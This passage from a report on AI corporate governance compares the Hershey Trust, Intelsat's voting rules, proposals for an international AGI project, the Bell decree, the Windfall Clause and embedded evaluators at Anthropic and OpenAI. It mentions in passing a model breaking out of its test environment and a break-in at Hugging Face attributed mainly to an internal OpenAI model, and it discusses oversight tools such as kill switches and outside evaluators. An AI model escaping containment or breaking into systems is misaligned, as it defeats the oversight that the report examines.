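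Fisher's intervention shows that a state can stop a controlling charity within weeks, even when the founder's documents give the trustees full power over its investments. The result also depends heavily on whom the official chooses to protect. The trust existed for the children at the school, but Fisher argued mainly on behalf of the local community, which included many voters. OpenAI's critics are relying on the same kind of official to protect a much larger and less organised group.

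The state still had influence over Hershey in 2016, when the company's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the snack maker Mondelez. Fortune (2016) reported that Pennsylvania's attorney general had a say in any change of ownership. Klick and Sitkoff doubt that attorneys general pay much attention to charities at other times, because routine supervision wins few votes. The trust's assets had grown to about $8.8 billion by 2005, but at the start of that year the school served no more children than it had in 1963.

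## Intelsat: a technology owned jointly by states

Governments jointly owned Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. It divided costs, returns and votes among its members by formula. Some researchers now propose a similar organisation for building AGI.

### How the United States came to share its satellites

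The United States could have built a global satellite network alone. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all of the country's international calls, told regulators that it planned to build one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, gives two reasons why the government stepped in. Most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. AT&T was also working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them, while the government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator.

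In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares, the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, Pelton (2025) recalls that the US government first thought Comsat might make a separate deal with each country. European governments negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. The Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country.

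### The 1964 voting rules

The negotiators signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress had acted. Under the main treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each government either invested directly or named a telecommunications body to do so. Each investor's quota set its share of costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61%, the European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. The treaty estimated the initial cost at $200 million, of which Comsat owed $122 million and Britain, with a quota of 8.4%, owed $16.8 million.

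Comsat held 61 of the 100 votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. The other members had only 39 votes, so nothing could pass without Comsat. But Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the extra 12.5 votes, so Comsat also needed some European support for these decisions.

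If members did not agree within 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 extra points, exactly what the three non-European allies held. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it. New members diluted everyone's quota, but the treaty limited their total to 17%, so Comsat's quota could not fall below 61% × 0.83, or 50.6%. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

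Comsat also managed the system, so the largest voter was also the main contractor. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology. By joining they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free use of inventions made for the system, and some influence. They also hoped their own industries would win work, because under the treaty Comsat was to spread contracts roughly in line with quotas when bids were equally good. Pelton traces the European rocket company Arianespace partly to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat.

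The Americans also had to promise to negotiate permanent terms by the end of the decade. All sides expected the other members to have more bargaining power by then, because their technology would have caught up.

### What the other members gained in 1973

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965. It reached every inhabited continent in 1969, and talks on the permanent agreements began that year. The new treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), took effect in February 1973.

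| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each investor's share | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| Largest member's vote | 61%, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
| Major decisions | 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote, in some cases 8.5 | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
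| Equal votes for states | None | In an assembly that considered general policy |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |

The second way of passing a major decision took away Comsat's veto. With 40% of the votes, Comsat could stop the other governors from reaching two-thirds. But if only Comsat and two other governors objected, the rest could go ahead whatever their share of the votes. Comsat now needed three allies to block a decision, whereas under the interim rules it had needed none.

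The other members could not have forced this change on the United States. To take effect, the permanent agreements had to be accepted by members with two-thirds of the old quotas, and Comsat held more than half. By 1973 the United States had the network it wanted. According to Forethought, it accepted the change because it cared most about early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence to control them.

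### A member's share in practice

Under the permanent rules, a member that accounted for 5% of satellite use also supplied 5% of the capital and received 5% of the payments to members. As an invented example, suppose Intelsat needs $100 million for new satellites and collects $80 million a year in charges. It spends $30 million on running costs and pays the other $50 million to its members, partly to repay their capital and partly as a return on it.

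| | Member with 5% of use | Member with 10% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the new satellites | $5 million | $10 million |
| Charges paid each year | $4 million | $8 million |
| Repayment and return each year | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Net annual payment | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Vote on the board | 5% | 10% |

Each member's net annual payment equals its share of the running costs. If Intelsat doubled its charges, the smaller member would pay $4 million more and get $4 million back, so no member could profit by overcharging another. In Hansmann's terms, Intelsat was a customer-owned cooperative. It aimed to pay a return close to the market cost of capital, with an allowance for risk, so members did not join hoping for enormous profits.

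Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. If the smaller member's use rose from 5% to 10% of the total, it would have to buy another 5% of the organisation from the others. If Intelsat had net assets of $400 million, that would cost the member $20 million, and its vote would double. Only international traffic and a few kinds of domestic traffic counted towards votes. Influence therefore changed with use, and members did not have to renegotiate it each time a country's traffic grew.

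### Why the arrangement ended

The interim treaty was meant to create a single global system. The permanent treaty let members set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat, whose assembly could only make recommendations about them. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over its ordinary telephone business.

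Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, it also had to lower them in poorer countries, where it could have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's political reason for supporting the system. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, largely because developed countries no longer backed it, according to Forethought.

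### The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill, who worked on the 2025 study, turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. The project would own the resulting models, and members could not train very large models outside it without permission.

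| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules, including non-members | 10% |
| Later buyers, including other countries and companies | 23% |

Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

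The requirement for founders' agreement matters because without it the United States could reach the two-thirds threshold by itself. If companies bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. The same would be true before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The proposal's summary includes the founders' agreement, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the allies could lose their protection on the decisions that protection was meant to cover.

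MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder part of them, so that unlocking a model would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures would give the allies some power to back up their votes. They would give less protection once the founders had unlocked a model for use, because someone could then copy it.

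Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to some models if they refrained from training their own frontier models. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Unlike the 1973 treaty, the draft gives members strong leverage against rival systems, but using it against China could start a serious conflict.

The 2025 study presents Intelsat as a promising model if governments want an international AGI project, but does not claim that such a project is desirable. MacAskill tentatively favours one but worries about slow decisions, bad management and too much concentration of power, especially compared with well-regulated private companies. He expects many of his details to be wrong, and acknowledges that limiting the founders to a small group would be unjust to most of the world's population.

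### The alternative modelled on CERN

Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on its council, although richer members pay more. CERN has no profits to distribute. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026) reported in August that a Nobel laureate had proposed a European CERN for AI.

Equal votes would protect smaller members much better than MacAskill's plan. Among his nine founders, the United States would have 11% of the votes instead of 52%. The United States would then be unlikely to join. A purely European laboratory would have no control over the American companies that lead the field, but it could still do useful safety research or give Europe models of its own.

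Without profit, there would be one less reason to release a model early, but taxpayers would have to pay for everything. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. CERN also publishes its results, which would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues that a European CERN for AI would have to settle who owns and governs what, and which communities benefit. CERN's rules offer little help in deciding which communities benefit, because physicists' discoveries seldom earn money directly, whereas a capable AI model would.

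### How far the comparison holds

A satellite telephone network is only useful if other countries connect to it, so the United States needed them to allow ground stations on their territory. It also needed them to agree on radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by equal votes. An American developer can sell an AI model abroad without building anything there, but US allies have power over the supply of chips. The most advanced ones come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought concludes that America depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. However, only a few countries have this power, and MacAskill's plan leaves one of them, Taiwan, out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

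Intelsat's members could also measure their use of its product. A telephone circuit in Brazil was much the same as one in France, so use was a fair basis for dividing costs and votes. People use AI for everything from translation to weapons research, and the amount of computing they use is a poor measure of the benefit or the danger. MacAskill bases votes on equity instead, which avoids this problem but gives up Intelsat's annual adjustment. Other countries could end up using most of the project's output while the United States kept its 52%.

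His plan does include a renegotiation, either five years after the project builds AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's smaller members could expect better terms later because they were catching up. But after five years with AGI, the country that controlled most of the project might be so far ahead that it no longer needed the others' consent.

AGI and communications satellites differ even more in how dangerous they are. A bad decision at Intelsat could waste money or delay a telephone service, but could not cause a catastrophe. Governments have more reason than shareholders to prevent harm to their own citizens, but the nine founding countries have only about 9% of the world's people. If harm from a model fell evenly across the world, their citizens would suffer about 9% of it, less than the 15% at which the owner in the earlier release example began to prefer delay. Military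 uses would also make the technology harder to share. American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems, and governments would guard AGI more closely.

Finally, Comsat began as a new company with a public mandate, before anyone had built a commercial satellite business. An AGI project would have to deal with companies that already have investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were together valued at almost $2 trillion in 2026. If the project bought them at that price, the United States would pay about $1 trillion for its 52%, and the other eight founders would pay $293 billion for their combined 15%. Intelsat's original budget was about $2 billion in today's money.

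MacAskill would avoid that bill by hiring the companies and letting those worth more than $1 trillion buy shares in the project. But the companies' value depends on selling models that the project would now own, so their investors would probably demand generous contracts or go to court. The companies' staff would also know far more about the models than the governments voting on them. Intelsat relied on Comsat to manage it for its first 15 years, and replacing an AI developer halfway through building AGI would be much harder than replacing Comsat.

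## What the cases share and whether they transfer to other technologies

The table compares ten arrangements and, for nine of them, lists a decision that the arrangement appears to have changed. No such decision is confirmed for the tenth, Anthropic's. In several cases, the people who elect the board have little or none of the residual claim.

| Case | Who elects the board | Who holds the residual claim | Who can undo the arrangement | A decision it changed | Evidence |
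|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's directors, who elected one another | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, if two attorneys general did not sue | The board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days | Strong: sworn testimony |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | All shareholders, including the Foundation | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | A Foundation committee requested two delays to models | Weak: no names or dates, and possibly earlier |
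| Anthropic since November 2026 | The Trust picks four directors, the founders three | Class A and Class N shareholders | Unclear without the Trust Agreement | None confirmed | Weak: one account of advice on Mythos |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, as owner | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet | Google refused DeepMind's bid for independence | Moderate: press reports |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | All shareholders | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg kept his ten-vote shares against most other votes | Strong: vote counts |
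| xAI and SpaceX | Elon Musk | All shareholders | Musk | xAI gave up its PBC status in 2024 | Strong: state records |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Independent directors filled nine of eleven seats | Unilever | The parent company, if its bylaw changes were lawful | The board announced an end to some sales, which Unilever overrode | Strong: court filings |
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation | All shareholders, including the foundation | No outside shareholder | The foundation forced out most of the board in 2025 | Strong: company announcements |
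| Hershey | The Hershey Trust | All shareholders, including the trust | The trustees, unless a court stops them | The trust called off a sale in 2002 after the state intervened | Strong: court records, share prices |
| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | Members, with votes based on use | The same members | The member governments | Intelsat's own staff replaced Comsat as manager | Strong: treaty text |

Most of the well-documented decisions are about control itself, such as who runs the organisation or who may buy it. Only the two delays at OpenAI clearly concern the safety of an AI model, and the evidence for them is thin. This is partly because lawsuits and contested elections leave public records. The table probably understates influence that leaves no record, such as a trustee privately talking a chief executive out of a bad idea, but it contains no confirmed example of an ownership structure preventing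 a serious accident.

### When staff and suppliers can leave

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out once most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. This suggests that formal rights fail against anyone who can take away something the organisation needs. DeepMind's history also supports this idea. It had no legal independence, but its researchers were hard to replace, and Google left it largely alone for years. European countries joined Intelsat on poor terms because they could not build satellites themselves, and got better terms as their technology improved.

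The ability of staff and investors to leave best explains the outcome of control disputes where the main assets are people's skills, as at an AI developer. It does not explain what happened at Novo Nordisk, where the foundation forced out most of the board and no threat from staff or investors reversed the decision. A drug company keeps its patents and factories even if people who disagree with the owner leave. Legal powers also mattered in other cases, since the guardians at Ben & Jerry's lost because Unilever held most of the legal rights, and Hershey's trustees faced a court order.

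That could change if AI models take over more of the research, because a developer would then depend less on its researchers and more on its computing suppliers. Anthropic already uses AI to speed up its model development significantly, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A future board might survive a staff revolt like OpenAI's but give in to pressure from a cloud company.

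### Amoral drift

A second explanation is that money gradually changes an organisation's priorities. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who describe a listed company whose shareholders care about more than money. A bidder offers them a high price because it plans to run the company more profitably and more harmfully.

Suppose one shareholder would gain $100 by selling to the bidder, but would give up $5,000 to avoid being responsible for the harm the takeover would cause. If her few shares have a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she weighs only $5 against the $100 and sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even though most shareholders would prefer it to fail. Directors who fear such a bid may make the harmful changes themselves to keep control.

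No bidder can take over OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX in this way, because the people who control the votes can refuse. *Amoral Drift* argues that AI companies drift anyway, because they pay essential staff and suppliers in shares. Employees on a fixed salary and suppliers waiting for payment gain little if a gamble succeeds, so they usually prefer a stable company, but shares give them a reason to want the gamble. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary shareholders, who were not much of a threat, and gave large stakes to people who could cripple them by leaving.

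Several events fit this account. OpenAI replaced its profit caps with ordinary shares and limited the mission's priority over profit to safety and security. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause while its revenue was growing fast. Other events do not fit. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms though it expected to lose billions of dollars. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, when its shares were worth far more than in 2023. Ben & Jerry's became more outspoken after two decades under a profit-seeking owner.

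Drift is also hard to distinguish from competition. Fear of less careful rivals could have led Anthropic to drop its pause commitments even if its managers had owned no shares. A better test would compare the views of employees who have large stakes with those of employees who have small ones, or compare employees' views before and after they could sell their shares. This would require data that the companies keep private.

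If drift is a problem, changing how companies pay people might help. *Amoral Drift* discusses share awards that grow if a developer meets safety goals over about three years and shrink if accidents happen. Whoever measures safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, so the chapter favours giving that job to an outside body resembling Anthropic's Trust. The awards would also not account for harm that appeared after the three years.

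A company could also pay staff and suppliers with cash borrowed from lenders who share its mission. The loan could be forgiven if the company met its social goals, or converted into shares if the founders abandoned them, which would dilute everyone else's stake. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders. Anthropic's computing commitments for a single year come to about $70 billion, so the shortage is probably worse now.

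### The people in the seats

Perhaps an organisation's formal structure matters less than who sits on its board. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The new directors worked with him, although the nonprofit's formal control had not changed.

Even the vote to dismiss Altman depended on who had recently left the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and press reports. The board had nine members in 2022, and three left in 2023: Reid Hoffman, who had conflicting investments; Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk; and Will Hurd, who was running for president. OpenAI had not replaced them by November, so a majority of the six remaining directors took four votes instead of the five that a board of nine would have required.

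Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026 also support this explanation, because the same structure allowed the company both to drop its pause commitments and to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

But even well-chosen people can achieve little if they lack the necessary powers. Ben & Jerry's directors were strongly committed to their cause but still lost. An independent director at Meta who wanted to end Zuckerberg's control would need his votes to stay on the board. Structure also affects who gets a seat. Zuckerberg can choose directors who accept his control, and Anthropic's trustees can choose successors who think as they do.

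*Amoral Drift* cites research that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management and when they think of themselves as owners. Anthropic's one-year terms may help trustees keep their distance, but *Amoral Drift* expresses doubt that people who serve so briefly will feel like owners. Trustees can serve repeated terms, which weakens this objection.

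The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. A guardian needs legal powers, the will to use them, and enough support from staff and suppliers for its decisions to last. Amoral drift may add to the pressure, but its effect is less clear in these cases.

### General-purpose technologies

Even a guardian with all these advantages controls only one company, while people use AI across most of the economy. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) use the term "general-purpose technologies" for inventions that have uses in many industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are standard examples.

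Better chips make it worthwhile to design new medical devices, and demand from device makers makes it worthwhile to improve the chips. But neither side receives the full benefit of its own work. Suppose an improvement would cost a chipmaker 60 and be worth 100 to its customers. If the chipmaker can charge them for only half of that value, it would earn only 50, so it does not make the improvement. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that private companies will tend to develop such technologies too little and too late.

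Safety complicates this, because when a customer misuses an AI model, much of the harm also falls on others rather than the developer. A cautious guardian may therefore prevent harm but worsen the shortage of useful inventions. The developer may be unable to predict either effect, because its customers will invent many of the model's uses.

### What one company's charter cannot reach

A charter binds only the company that adopts it. If Anthropic's board delayed a model, Google could still release a similar one. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Customers may use a model in ways its developer never sees, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Suppliers may also have rights, such as Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models.

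Restraint by one company may still be worthwhile, depending on how likely its rivals are to go ahead. In the release example at the start of the report, a delay cost the developer 20 in earnings and avoided 130 of harm. Suppose a rival releases an equally dangerous model at once with probability *r*, and a second release adds no further harm. The delay then avoids an expected

130 × (1 − *r*).

A guardian who gives earnings and harm equal weight should delay if this is more than 20, that is, if *r* is below about 85%. If the rival takes more customers and delay costs 60, the limit falls to about 54%. The argument that somebody else will release the model anyway is therefore weaker than it sounds when there is one rival, but it becomes much stronger when there are several. If five rivals each have an independent 30% chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one does is 83%.

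### The Bell decree of 1956

A government can change how a technology spreads without changing who owns the company that developed it. In 1949 the US government brought an antitrust case against the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, for shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell owned both the telephone network and the factories that supplied it. A 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, left this ownership in place but required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

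Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether the licences led to more inventions. Patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so citation counts roughly measure follow-on innovation. The study compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of exactly matched patents that others owned and the decree did not cover. If both groups would have followed the same trend without the decree, then the decree caused any extra citations of Bell's patents.

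Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working-paper version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* estimates the increase at 17%. The researchers' VoxEU summary, *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, puts it at about 1,000 extra citations in the first five years. Together, these figures imply that Bell's patents would have received about 5,900 citations without the decree. The researchers roughly estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. More than two-thirds of the increase came from young and small companies and individual inventors.

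The timing slightly weakens the case that the decree caused the increase, because Fackler dates the start to 1955, the year before the decree. Inventors may have expected a settlement, or interest in Bell's technology may have been rising for another reason. The second explanation is less likely because companies that the decree did not affect did not cite Bell's patents more often.

In telecommunications, a newcomer could now use Bell's patents but still had trouble finding customers, because Bell bought equipment from its own factories. This probably explains why innovation did not increase there. Free licences helped where patents were the main obstacle.

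The decree is a poor model for AI safety in one respect. Bell's patents did more good as more people used them, whereas forcing a developer to share a model that could help build a weapon would spread the danger. But the decree gave outside inventors a specific right regardless of who ran the company, which no change to Bell's board could have guaranteed.

### When a template could transfer

The cases suggest four conditions under which an ownership arrangement could help govern a whole technology.

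The technology must have few producers, so that one company's restraint, or an agreement among several, affects most of the supply. Few companies can train the most capable AI models, but many more can modify an open-weight one. The machines that make the most advanced chips fit this requirement better, because only one company, ASML, supplies them. Electric motors would fit it poorly, because a cautious manufacturer would lose its customers to competitors.

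Any transfer of control needs a trigger that an outsider can verify. Unpaid rent is such a trigger in Anthropic's chip leases, but OpenAI and Microsoft never found an equally clear test for AGI. A safety rule could depend on a measurable event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, though somebody would have to detect and report it.

Someone must have legal standing, meaning the right to bring a case, and be willing to use it to enforce the arrangement. Pennsylvania's attorney general had standing to stop the sale of Hershey. Only shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and they may prefer profit.

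Finally, guardians need information and staff of their own. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the right to halt releases in summer 2026, but there is no evidence that anyone told it about the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose changing state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They take the idea from the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The committee would consult inside and outside experts, recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the rules. They accept that this would cost start-ups money, but think the danger justifies it.

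The proposal would cover several companies at once and bring expertise that most boards lack. In October 2026, neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee had made a career in AI research. But the proposed committee would only recommend rules, which a board could reject, whereas OpenAI's SSC can already halt a release. A founder with most of the votes could also replace members who caused trouble, unless the law protected them.

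Corporate law also has gaps. The proposal covers start-ups, which would apparently leave out Google and Meta. A company could also reincorporate in a state without the requirement, much as The Trade Desk moved from Delaware to Nevada. A federal rule for every developer above a certain size would close both gaps. It would also need to specify who could sue if a company appointed a committee and then ignored it.

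### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, deals with profit instead of safety. AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to world economic output. For example, suppose a company must give away half of its annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $400 billion.

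The clause meets two of the conditions fairly well. Few companies could ever earn so much, and auditors can measure profit far more easily than they can identify AGI. A company might still move profit elsewhere to avoid paying. The clause is also easier to sign because it costs very little now.

Enforcement is the weak point of a Windfall Clause, as OpenAI's profit caps show. In 2019 OpenAI promised its nonprofit everything above the caps, but in 2025 it replaced that right with shares, before it had paid out anything close to the capped amounts. A Windfall Clause would need a beneficiary who could sue and who did not depend on the company. Even then, it would do little to slow a dangerous release, because a developer would keep all the extra profit from releasing early if it was below the clause's threshold, and half if it was above.

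### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could give guardians some of the information they lack. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings.

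The company can still limit what readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence was removed.

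In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like", for a team of six | Conclusions, with cuts to non-public information |
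| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed subjects only, for a team of six over four months | Two reports, with cuts to confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks | Results on released models only |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not provide such access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

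OpenAI also has a lot of control over the process. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published its own principles for assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on their requests for more access. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

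Under Transluce's terms, the SSC will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This could matter more than the public report, because Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of these. The committee could therefore learn about a similar danger from Transluce even if the public did not. Anthropic could give its trustees METR's complete findings in the same way.

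The sharpest criticism is Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written a month before Anthropic announced METR's access. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors placed in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. He adds that METR had only about 35 employees, social ties to AI companies' staff, and free use of their models for research, though it refuses their money. The tone is heated, and Gyges offers no evidence that these ties have changed a finding. METR's disclosure of Anthropic's cuts counts slightly in METR's favour. But the objection about power is sound, because a bank cannot remove its government supervisor.

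Evaluators do have one advantage over a company's own guardians, because they can work at several companies. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may notice when one of them neglects a precaution that the other takes. A law could strengthen this advantage by requiring every leading developer to admit evaluators, so that their access no longer depended on the companies' goodwill. It could also give a regulator the right to see the evaluators' full findings and act on them.
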